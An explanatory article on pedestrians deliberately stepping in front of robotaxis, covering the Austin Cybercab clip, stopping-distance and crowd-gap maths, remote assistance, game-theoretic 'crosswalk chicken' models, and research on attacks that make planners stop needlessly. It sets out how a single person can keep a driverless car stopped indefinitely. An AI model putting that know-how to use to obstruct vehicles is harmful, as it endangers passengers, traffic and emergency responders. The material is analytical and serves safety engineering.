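# Deliberately stepping in front of self-driving cars: how obstruction works and how the cars should respond

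## What does it mean to stop a self-driving car by stepping in front of it?

Self-driving cars stop for people in the road, so anyone on foot can stop one by stepping in front of it. In early September 2026, a man in Austin, Texas, did this repeatedly to a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Carscoops' *PSA*, a clip that spread on social media shows the man standing behind a pole, apparently to hide from the car, and then jumping into the street in front of it. The Cybercab stopped. He ran alongside it, crossed back into the street and later made two more attempts, staying off the roadway in the last. The car stopped every time. About 13 seconds into the clip, the driver of a blue Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab, changed lanes quickly and drove past.

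Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla had sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets on September 3, so the service was less than a week old when the clip appeared. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, noted that the man did this in broad daylight, without the excuse of the late hour and alcohol that may explain some earlier cases. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, relaying another outlet in *特斯拉无人车投入运营* (2026), reported that after repeated emergency braking the car stayed in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on and held up traffic. Carscoops does not mention this. None of these accounts mentions an injury or a passenger.

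An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The Cybercab is a robotaxi, a car for hire that an ADS drives, usually with no staff on board. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for these systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. A blocker is a person on foot who deliberately obstructs a self-driving car, whatever the motive. Someone who falls or faints in the road is not a blocker, although from the car's position the two can look much alike.

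### How the car comes to a stop

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving cars. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses a definition of driving that includes detecting and classifying objects, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. An automated driving system (ADS) repeats these tasks many times a second. Cameras, and on many cars radar and laser rangefinders, scan the surroundings. Software finds the objects in each scan, labels them as pedestrians, cyclists, cars and so on, and tracks their position and speed from one scan to the next.

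The system then has to estimate where each object will go. For a person on the pavement, it may assign probabilities to several possible paths, such as walking on, waiting at the kerb or turning into the road. Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) calls prediction the most challenging part, because the cars lack a human driver's instincts. Prediction is even harder for a man behind a pole, because the sensors may detect only part of him and nothing in his earlier movement suggests that he will step into the road.

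Next, the planning software compares possible paths and speeds for the car and rejects those that would bring it too close to where a person is or may soon be. If it rejects every way forward, the car brakes. A video from December 2022 shows part of this process. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, posted the clip of a man running in front of a Cruise car in San Francisco. According to Fox News, it showed the view through the windscreen beside a digital rendering of the objects around the car and its planned path.

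A car's braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. A car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 17.5 metres from 35. It also travels some distance before the brakes take effect. Saying that a car "always stops" for people therefore means only that it always tries to, and it will hit a blocker who jumps out too late.

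The car drives on once the road clears. If the person stays or keeps coming back, the car makes no progress. This is a case of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

### What happens when the car stays stuck

A stuck car can request remote assistance from staff who advise or instruct it, usually without steering it directly. Waymo (2024), which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares this to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, a person supplies context, and the ADS remains in control throughout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can only work if few cars need help at the same moment.

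Companies differ in how much their remote staff can do. Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its assistants can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told Markey that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that this had never happened outside training. All seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how many of those cases involve someone standing in the way.

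Remote assistance suits a car that cannot make sense of a scene, such as an unusual road closure. When someone deliberately blocks the car, the automated driving system (ADS) may have classified the person and planned correctly, and the remote assistant sees the same obstruction through the cameras. The assistant can suggest another route if there is room, or call the police.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, an ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Braking for a pedestrian does not count, since that is ordinary driving. *Automated Vehicles*, a Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consultation on British driving law that closed in February 2019, quotes an engineering definition that allows the car to stop at the roadside or in its lane, and adds that no standards yet existed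 for what qualifies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A car with people standing around it cannot pull over, so its safest option may be to stay stopped in a live traffic lane, which is what the blocker wanted. The Cybercab with its hazard lights on may have been in this state.

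Official figures will include only some of these obstructions. California now collects data on hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations", according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state defines an immobilization as a stop in a travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it away, so a robotaxi that waits five minutes for a prankster to leave and then continues by itself doesn't count as one.

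### Why this is denial of service

In computing, a denial-of-service attack stops a system from doing its job without breaking into it or damaging it. The usual example is a flood of requests that leaves a website too busy to answer its real visitors. Stepping in front of a self-driving car works the same way. The blocker does not touch the software, and every part of the car works as designed. The sensors detect the person accurately, the planner finds no safe way forward and the brakes keep the car still. The blocker exploits the safety rule itself, so a fix would have to change when the car stops for people, whereas engineers can patch an ordinary security hole without removing anything users need.

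The law also mostly treats obstructing a self-driving car as separate from hacking one. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission list standing in front of an automated vehicle to obstruct it and hacking its software to make it crash as separate examples of new kinds of mischief. California's rules define cyber security as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, so a pedestrian blocking the car falls outside the definition.

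The comparison with an internet attack has limits, some of which favour the car. An internet attacker can hide on another continent and strike thousands of machines at once. A person blocking a car has to be there, in view of its cameras and at risk of being hit, and holds up only that car and the traffic behind it. But blocking takes no skill or equipment. People also blocked vehicles before automation. KQED recalls that San Francisco activists blockaded the private buses that carried Google's employees to work. A human driver, though, can get out and argue, and a person who steps in front of the car cannot be sure that the driver is paying attention.

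### Five motives, and who pays

The mildest motive is to cross the road. A pedestrian who knows that the car will yield walks out without waiting for a gap. The two Law Commissions found many examples in early trials of people stepping in front of automated vehicles, and noted that pedestrians who fail to give way can make it difficult for a vehicle to leave a car park. Each crossing saves the pedestrian a few seconds and delays the passengers and the drivers behind by the same amount. At a marked crossing the pedestrian will often have priority anyway, so this kind of obstruction can be hard to distinguish from normal use of the street. The delay becomes a serious problem when one person after another steps out.

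Other people want to test the car. The Austin man did, at least on his first jump, and so did the man in Vogt's video. Hope (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Avoids Hitting Pedestrian*, called that ten-second episode an ill-advised stunt, and Vogt wrote that such things made him "embarrassed for our species". Testers take most of the physical danger themselves, but they also force a sudden stop on any passengers and on the driver behind, who has no warning and may hit the back of the car. Carscoops made this point about the Jeep, whose driver happened to be alert.

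A nuisance blocker, unlike a curious one, already knows that the car will stop and enjoys making it do so. Players of online games call this griefing, which means harassing others for amusement or out of hostility. Wang (2025) reports an example in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*. Shortly before two in the morning, around the start of September 2025, a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District cheered as men climbed onto a Waymo. Three of the company's cars stalled, and the police came. The operator lost the use of those cars, and the public paid for the officers.

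Protesters want the obstruction to be noticed. In 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis with traffic cones before a state commission voted on them. The group used cones rather than their own bodies, so the campaign is only a comparison, but the same grievance could lead people to stand in the road. Manissa Maharawal, a scholar of such protests, told KQED that residents have little say when technology companies test products in their city. The cost to an operator can be small. In Denver in autumn 2026, a man repeatedly trapped Waymos with his own car and cones and threw eggs at them. His motive has not been established. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, put the company's loss at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime.

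Some people stop occupied robotaxis to harass or rob the passengers. This is the most serious motive, and the passengers suffer nearly all of the harm. In a Cybercab, they can't drive away because the car has no driving controls. Stone Fox Capital, an investment account on X, shared the Austin clip and suggested that a robotaxi's inability to evade an attacker was probably a design flaw.

Whatever the motive, stopping a robotaxi can also harm people outside the dispute. The clearest evidence comes from cars that stopped without any reported blocker. One driver sat behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes before calling the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. Fortune (2023) quoted a San Francisco official who complained that robotaxis had blocked fire engines and run over hoses. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote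 human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to climb into a Waymo and drive it into a garage during the response to a shooting. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. Even a delay that short can matter to someone who is bleeding, and a deliberately blocked car could hold up an ambulance for just as long.

### The dilemma

The difficulty is that the sensors detect the same thing, a person in the way, in all five cases and when the person doesn't mean to obstruct the car at all. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that people may take advantage if they know the cars always stop. An exception to the rule of always stopping would weaken that incentive, but it would also apply to anyone the system mistook for a blocker.

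A person can stay in front of a car and fail to respond, as a blocker does, without meaning to obstruct it. A man with dementia may stand in the road and ignore the horn, a wheelchair user may have a wheel caught in a tram track, and an elderly woman may need far longer to cross than the software predicts. The commissions considered edging through, in which a car moves slowly towards people and may touch or hurt someone who does not move. Human drivers with right of way sometimes do this. The commissions observed that it would be unacceptable if the people in the road had gathered around a casualty, and a scene that is clear to a human driver may be less clear to an ADS.

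Two events in San Francisco show that people can end up in front of a self-driving car by accident. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crossing in Noe Valley, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the father's view that the car had nearly run her over and the company's reply that it would not have hit her. On either account, she needed a car that stops for a person on the ground, regardless of why the person is there. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, then moved forward and dragged her 20 feet, according to the report to Cruise's directors that Dan Luu republished.

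A car that waits for a prankster wastes a few minutes, but one that drives into an injured person may kill them. An empty robotaxi on a quiet street should therefore wait. The choice is less clear when an ambulance is stuck behind the car, or when the person blocking it is trying to open the passenger's door.

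## Why does the car stop, and how can one person keep it stopped?

A self-driving car's planner brakes when it finds no safe path. Many cars also have a simpler safeguard, which Camara and Fox (2022) describe in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* as a low-level system that halts the vehicle when lidar, a laser rangefinder, detects any obstruction within a short distance. This system does not predict where the obstruction will go, so someone standing at the bumper keeps the car stopped even if the planner has correctly predicted that he is about to walk away.

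### The distance a car needs

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the car's speed, t is the time between the person's appearance and the moment the brakes take hold, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The term vt is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and v²/(2μg) is the braking distance given earlier, with μg as the deceleration.

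At 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 metres per second, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 5.6 metres before braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a reasonable value for a dry road, it needs another 9.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 14.7 metres. At 35 miles per hour the total is 25.7 metres. If rain halves the friction, the total at 25 miles per hour rises to 23.8 metres. Better software can shorten only the distance covered before braking, and halving the reaction time saves 2.8 metres at 25 miles per hour.

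Camara and Fox use this formula in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation* to mark out a "crash zone" in front of a moving car, where neither the car nor the person can prevent a collision. If a man steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 miles per hour and stays there, the car hits him at about 18 miles per hour. If he steps out 5 metres ahead, it hits him before the brakes start to slow it.

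Just beyond the crash zone, the car can still stop in time, but the person can't get out of its way. A pedestrian who takes half a second to react and then walks at 1.4 metres per second needs almost two seconds to clear the path of a car two metres wide. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 21.6 metres in that time, so anyone who steps out between 14.7 and 21.6 metres ahead of it depends on the car to brake.

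Not every ADS reliably stops for pedestrians. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulation at the University of Michigan. When a simulated pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. The testers had given the software everyone's exact position, so poor sensors were not the cause. But Autoware is a poor substitute for a robotaxi in such tests. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver on a simulated city route, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software on a track at 20 miles per hour. It avoided a child-sized dummy in all five cases, but five are too few to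 show how often it would fail. Whether a car stops depends on its software, its speed and the state of the road, so a blocker who assumes that these cars always stop is taking a risk.

### How the car starts again

Once the car has stopped, the software needs a rule for when to move again. If the car moved as soon as the path looked clear, it would lurch forward whenever its sensors briefly lost sight of someone. Engineers can prevent this by adding a delay. *HALO* (2025), a safety design for driverless racing cars, uses one. When the software detects a fault, it sends a stop signal to the speed controller, which sets the target speed to zero. The controller drops the stop only after a set time without a new stop signal. The racing car stops for faults rather than pedestrians, but the same logic would work for a person in the road. The timer would start when the person left and reset if anyone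 returned.

In the Michigan tests, Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, and in 39% of the 150 runs it stayed more than 8 metres away. In 140 runs it waited several seconds after the person had left its path before driving on. The summary results use a different scoring method, under which the share of overcautious restarts was 71%.

The car has good reason to wait after a pedestrian leaves the road, because the pedestrian may turn back for a dropped glove, or a child may be following a parent. But the wait also multiplies the effect of each obstruction. Someone who spends one second in the road delays the car for that second, the wait afterwards and the time it needs to get back up to speed.

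### Waiting for a gap in a crowd

Even people who have no wish to obstruct the car can hold it for a long time if there are enough of them. Suppose that they step into its path at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ people per second. The car needs g seconds with nobody in the way, including any restart delay, before it can get through. (Here g stands for the gap, not for gravity.)

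The chance that the gap between one person and the next lasts at least g seconds is e^(−λg). On average, the car therefore sits through e^(λg) − 1 gaps that are too short. Each of these lasts 1/λ − g/(e^(λg) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives

mean wait = (e^(λg) − λg − 1)/λ

Traffic engineers use the same formula for a pedestrian waiting to cross a stream of cars. These are the results for a car that needs a four-second gap.

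| People stepping out | Average number of gaps that are too short | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One every 4 seconds | 1.7 | 2.9 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 6.4 | 8.8 seconds |
| One per second | 54 | 50 seconds |
| Two per second | 2,980 | 25 minutes |

The wait grows exponentially with the flow of people. Between the top and bottom rows, the flow rises eightfold and the wait about 500-fold. A robotaxi that crosses a street easily at ten in the morning can therefore get stuck there when a concert ends.

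The length of the gap the car needs matters just as much. If people arrive at an average rate of one per second, a car that needs a three-second gap waits 16 seconds on average, and one that needs a five-second gap waits 142 seconds. Adding a second or two to the restart delay for safety can therefore determine whether the car gets through a busy crossing at all.

Real crowds will usually be easier for a car to cross than the formula predicts. People walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps between groups, and many hang back when a car starts to move, though the formula assumes that nobody does.

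### One person who keeps coming back

The formula also assumes that people step out without regard to what the car is doing, so a long enough gap eventually occurs by chance and the wait ends. A blocker watches the car and steps back into the road when it sets off, which removes the gaps the car needs.

Suppose the pedestrian returns with probability q each time the car tries to leave, and each failed attempt takes c seconds. The car then fails q/(1 − q) times on average, so the average delay is cq/(1 − q) seconds. If each attempt takes ten seconds, the average delay is a minute and a half when he comes back nine times out of ten, and sixteen and a half minutes when he comes back 99 times out of 100. If he always comes back, the formula gives no finite answer, and the delay lasts until he decides to leave.

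He also needs far less effort than a crowd. In the example above, about 3,000 people had to cross in front of the car to hold it for 25 minutes. One man can hold it that long by stepping out every ten seconds, 150 times in all, or by standing in the lane.

The danger also does little to discourage the person after the first stop, because most of the physical risk comes when he first jumps out. A car that has just set off and is moving at 5 miles per hour can stop in about 1.5 metres, a tenth of the distance it needs at 25 miles per hour.

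### Would better prediction help?

A car may get stuck because it cannot find a safe way past people, and better forecasts of their movements might help. Roboticists have worked on this for years as the freezing robot problem, but they have used that name for two different failures.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied a robot trying to get through a dense crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rejects every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Many researchers attributed this to uncertainty about where people will walk, so they tried to make the forecasts more precise. If the robot's estimate of a woman's walking speed is off by half a metre per second, its estimate of her position will be off by two metres after four seconds. The area in which she might be keeps growing, and with a dozen people these areas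 soon cover the floor.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that uncertainty makes freezing worse but is not the root cause. Suppose a robot knows exactly which path every person will take, and looks for the route with the lowest score, where length and collisions both raise the score. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths use up the free space, and even the best route's score rises without limit. Uncertainty spreads each person over a larger area, which can only raise the score further. Even with near-perfect forecasts, a robot that meets a few people walking shoulder to shoulder goes all the way round them, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

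The mistake is to forecast people's movements as if the robot were not there. In a real crowd, people make room for one another. Trautman therefore predicted the robot's path and everyone else's together. His method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, and then multiplies these forecasts by a factor that depends on the distance d between any two of them:

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²))

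The number h sets how far the effect reaches, and α, which is just below 1, sets its strength. The factor is close to zero when two paths nearly meet and close to one when they are far apart. This makes combinations of paths that end in a collision very unlikely. In the likely combinations, everyone changes course slightly to let the others pass. The robot follows its own path in the most likely combination.

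Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during the lunchtime rush. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version.

Joint prediction worked because the diners, unlike a blocker, were also trying to get past the robot. Trautman considered what happens when someone refuses to cooperate. The robot initially predicts that the person will make room, but as it gets closer, the evidence against that prediction outweighs it, and the robot steers around them. A car in a traffic lane often has no room to do this, and a blocker can sidestep to stay in front of it. With better prediction, the car would only determine sooner that the blocker won't make way,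 and the safe response would still be to stay stopped.

A planner could instead assume that everyone will give way. Trautman rejected this for his robot because it would be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". A car with such a planner would edge forward, relying on the people in front of it to move.

Camara and Fox credit the name "freezing robot problem" to Trautman and Krause but use it for a different problem, which is the one that matters for deliberate obstruction. In their version, pedestrians learn that the car always yields and start to walk out in front of it every time. If everyone did this, the car would make no progress in busy areas. Even perfect forecasts would not free it, because the problem is what people expect of the car. Solving it means giving people a reason to let the car pass. Camara and Fox attempt this with Sequential Chicken, a game-theoretic model in which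 the car does not always yield.

### Cars that stop for no good reason

Some stops are mistakes that engineers can remove without making the car less careful around people. Security researchers have looked for these mistakes because an attacker might trigger them on purpose. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) carried out what they believed was the first systematic search. They defined semantic denial of service as an attack that makes the planner replace a normal driving decision with an overcautious one, so that the car is seriously delayed or never completes its journey. The attack is called "semantic" because the fault lies in what the planner decides. The program runs normally but stops a car that should have kept going.

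This definition excludes a person standing in front of the car. Wan and colleagues say that an obstacle placed directly ahead does not expose a flaw, because the car should stop for it. They were interested in cars that stop when their way is clear.

To find such cases automatically, they defined excessive caution using "planning invariants", which are conditions under which a car that follows normal driving practice should stick to its decision. For example, a car should keep driving along its lane if everything around it is outside the lane and will stay there. Their tool, PlanFuzz, generated large numbers of traffic scenes that met these conditions and checked whether the planner abandoned its decision anyway. To guide the search, it favoured scenes that brought the planner close to doing so and varied them further. A version of PlanFuzz without this guidance found the same flaws but took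 about 4.5 times as long on average. A general-purpose testing tool, which had neither the guidance nor the rules that kept each scene within the conditions, found none of them in 24-hour runs.

The researchers tested three planners from two open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo and an earlier version of Autoware, and found nine previously unknown flaws. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could make it abandon a manoeuvre it needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, the car stood in front of an empty stretch of lane for about 30 minutes. The team then read the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved. They also drove a real car by hand past a similar scene and fed the recorded laser scans to the planner, which output a decision to stop at every frame.

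One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from safety margins that were too wide or from rules that wrongly predicted what other road users would do. In two of them, the planner too readily treated pedestrians near a crossing as being in its way. The eight are harder to fix, because a narrower margin that keeps the car moving may also let it hit someone. Wan and colleagues suggested margins that shrink as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room, and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects. They left both for later work.

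The study is now mostly of historical interest. It covered planners with hand-written rules, when Wan and colleagues still considered planners that learn from data experimental. In 2026, Liu and colleagues described end-to-end systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, as increasingly common. Wan and colleagues also did not test a commercial robotaxi. Their closest evidence was a passenger's video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. They suspected the planner because the screen in the car showed the surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm this. The car called for remote help twice, which made the situation worse.

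Later work suggests that needless stopping has causes beyond those nine flaws. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on a newer version of Apollo and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. At least 156 of the 520 were cases where the car stopped and stayed stopped. The traffic in these tests was fairly simple, with one other vehicle and no pedestrians.

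Self-driving cars can also block one another. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies deadlocks, in which each car in a group waits for another to go. Its method draws an arrow from every stopped car to the car it is waiting for, and a closed loop of arrows is a deadlock. The method produced about 188 deadlocks in simulation, against 59 for the best rival method. One of the two driving systems tested relies on a learned model, so cars that learn to drive from data can deadlock too.

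A rule about who goes first can resolve a deadlock between cars. Each car in the loop will leave when it can, so once one moves, the others can follow. The rule doesn't work against a blocker, because he isn't waiting to get anywhere and will stay put even if he is given priority.

### Controllers without memory

Some failures in Apollo show what can go wrong when a car loses information about its recent past. Apollo runs in short cycles called frames. In each frame, it classifies the current situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. To stop the car, it places a virtual "stop wall" on the road ahead and removes the wall when the car may go.

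In one failure that Kim and colleagues describe, the front of the car had just crossed the line at a stop sign when Apollo calculated a new route. This erased the planning history. Because the car was already over the line, Apollo then classified the scene as ordinary lane following. Only the stop-sign routine could remove the stop wall, and that routine was no longer running, so the car stayed there permanently. The researchers' patches eliminated this fault and three others, with no apparent side effects.

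In another failure, the car was stuck behind a stationary vehicle near a junction, where Apollo forbids lane changes. According to Apollo's documentation, a car that has been stationary for a long time should find another route and leave, but the researchers found no code that does this in that situation. They did not patch this one, because that would have meant writing the missing feature.

A blocker benefits from the same kind of gap. In the simplest design, the controller chooses its action from the current state of the world alone, or a = π(s), where s is the state, a is the action and π is the rule for choosing it. If s contains only the present positions and speeds of everything nearby, a man who steps out for the tenth time produces the same s as he did the first time, so the controller again brakes, waits for the road to clear and sets off. The restart timer covers only the last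 few seconds, and although the tracking software follows him from one scan to the next while he is in view, it may drop him if he spends long enough behind a parked van and register him as a new pedestrian when he comes out.

A small amount of memory would change this. The controller could count how many starts it has abandoned in the past ten minutes, n, and choose its action from both s and n, a = π(s, n). After three failed starts it could call for remote assistance, look for another street or tell the passengers what is happening, instead of making a fourth identical attempt. Keeping the count does not require recognising the man, which is a harder problem.

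Memory should not affect the decision to brake, though, because the tenth person to step out may be a child who had nothing to do with the previous nine obstructions. This also makes it hard to tell from a video whether a car has any memory. The Cybercab in Austin stopped at each of the man's attempts, which is what a car should do whether or not it remembers the earlier ones.

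## Do people take advantage of cars that always stop?

Camara and Fox's version of the freezing robot problem arises only if pedestrians learn that a car always yields and take advantage of it. Adam Millard-Ball, then an assistant professor of environmental studies at UC Santa Cruz, predicted that they would. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), he used game theory to work out what happens at a crossing when a cautious machine replaces the driver. The article first appeared online on October 26, 2016, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

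### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for planners, applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that approach a crossing at the same time. Each can go or give way, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
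| Pedestrian walks | She crosses at once and the car loses time | They collide, which is worst for both and far worse for her |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose time | The car passes at once and she loses time |

Chicken has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going, or the pedestrian walks and the driver stops. In each, both are making the best choice given what they expect the other to do. Local habit largely determines which outcome occurs. A UC Santa Cruz profile of Millard-Ball gives the example of Manhattan, where pedestrians often insist on their priority at crossings and drivers expect them to. Pedestrians have the same legal priority elsewhere in the United States, but the authorities almost never enforce it, and in many places pedestrians let the car go first.

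Pedestrians wait for cars to pass because some drivers will not stop. Hardly any driver wants to run someone down, but a pedestrian can't rule out that a particular driver is drunk, distracted or a sociopath. She weighs the time she would save by stepping out against the chance of injury or death.

An inequality captures this trade-off. Let b be what she gains by crossing at once, C the cost to her of being hit, and p the probability that the car fails to stop. Compared with waiting, stepping out pays if

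(1 − p)b > pC, which means p < b/(b + C)

If being hit is 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting to cross, she should step out only when fewer than about one car in 100,000 would fail to stop. If even one driver in 1,000 wouldn't brake for her, the risk is still a hundred times too high. The few drivers who wouldn't stop therefore deter her from stepping out in front of the many who would.

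With a self-driving car, p falls close to zero because the car doesn't drink, look at a phone or break the law. Millard-Ball adds that the car must be able to see the pedestrian and have room to brake, so people still have to keep out of the crash zone just ahead of a moving car. Beyond that zone, a pedestrian does best to walk out, however much a collision would hurt, because a collision is so unlikely. Millard-Ball also observes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, and a self-driving car can't do that.

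In his model, the pedestrian yields to the human driver but walks out in front of the self-driving car, which stops. Thompson and Read (2019), in *Nothing to fear?*, reached the same result with a similar game. Their pedestrian has a small incentive to stay on the kerb when facing a human driver, who has a strong incentive to go, but can cross every time if the car poses no threat. The agreement is weak support for the prediction, because both games assume that the car always stops and that the pedestrian knows it.

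The pedestrian in these games, unlike a blocker, wants to reach the other side, and the car can go once she gets there. The model explains why a blocker can succeed, because he faces the same low risk, but it doesn't explain why he would want to, since he saves no time by standing in the road.

### Three futures for cities

Millard-Ball expected the largest effects in dense city centres, where many people want to cross. He wrote that, for the passenger, the ride would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three ways cities might then develop.

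He called the first future "pedestrian supremacy". People cross wherever they like, and cars become so slow in the city centre that passengers get out at its edge and walk. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets* reported that he also expected cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane and parents to feel more confident about letting children play in residential streets. He told UC Santa Cruz that he would enjoy living in a pedestrian-friendly city. In this future, everyone outside the car benefits from what a robotaxi company would see as obstruction.

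In the second, governments protect the flow of traffic with fences, barriers and fines. Pedestrians who break the law risk a ticket and are mainly liable for a collision, so people hesitate at the kerb. Thompson and Read thought that fencing off the roads would be enormously expensive and would spoil the streets. They added that cities could separate cars from people now, and would then have much less need for self-driving technology.

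In the third future, people still drive. A commuter who could read or watch a film in a self-driving car drives herself instead because she gets to work sooner, since pedestrians still fear that she might not stop. This would preserve the danger from human drivers that self-driving cars are meant to remove.

### Which cars will stop?

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars will stop for them. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball pointed this out himself. While self-driving cars are slowly spreading, people may be unable to tell them from other cars and may wait until they are sure a car has seen them.

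A pedestrian who can recognise self-driving cars can take advantage of the first one she meets. If she can't tell them from human-driven cars, her risk is the average for all traffic. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop and that self-driving cars never fail. Self-driving cars would then have to make up about 99% of the traffic to bring the average below one in 100,000.

Robotaxis are currently easy to recognise. Waymo's cars carry prominent sensors on the roof, and an empty Cybercab clearly has no driver. But a pedestrian who steps in front of one on a wide road also has to get past the cars in the other lanes, which may have human drivers. If a share s of all cars is self-driving and one car approaches in each of n lanes, the chance that all of them are self-driving is sⁿ. When self-driving cars make up 5% of traffic, the chance is one in 400 on a two-lane road. At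 50%, it is one in four on two lanes and one in 16 on four. Even at 90%, about a third of crossings on a four-lane road would involve at least one human driver.

On a narrow street, though, a robotaxi that stops also holds back the cars behind it, so a single recognisable car can shield a pedestrian from a queue of human drivers. She is safe only if nobody overtakes it, as the Jeep driver in Austin did. Thompson and Read saw a wider danger in mixed traffic, and were developing simulations in which the inconsistency between self-driving and human-driven cars could lead to more crashes during the transition.

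Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to quantify the change in pedestrians' behaviour. In their entry game, set away from any marked crossing, the pedestrian first walks out or stays on the pavement, and the car then brakes or keeps going. At 1.4 metres per second, she needs about 2.67 seconds to cross a 3.75-metre-wide lane. If the car is too far away to reach her in that time, she crosses and it keeps going. If it is closer but braking would delay it long enough for her to cross, she crosses and it brakes. Otherwise, she stays on the pavement.

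The shortest gap she will accept is therefore the distance that a braking car covers while she crosses:

d = vt − a(t − r)²/2

where v is the car's speed, t her crossing time, a the car's deceleration and r the driver's reaction time. Michieli and Badia assumed gentle braking of 2.5 metres per second squared. They gave the self-driving car an average speed of 30 kilometres per hour and no reaction time, and the human driver an average of 50 kilometres per hour and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. At these averages, the pedestrian needs a gap of about 13 metres in front of the self-driving car and 35 metres in front of the human driver. Over a million simulated encounters, she crossed more often in front of self-driving cars.

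Two thirds of the difference between 13 and 35 metres comes from assuming that self-driving cars drive more slowly. At 30 kilometres per hour, a human driver would need only about 21 metres. The game therefore supports a weaker prediction than Millard-Ball's. It predicts that people will cross more often in front of a car that is slow and quick to react, as they would if human drivers slowed down. They can do so without intending to exploit the car.

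### What people did around driverless shuttles

Millard-Ball had not tested the idea when his article came out. He told UC Santa Cruz that he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed them a bit too late. Manufacturers such as Mercedes and Volvo were already worried that people would bully cars they recognised as self-driving. In 2019, *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, by Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, examined how people had actually behaved.

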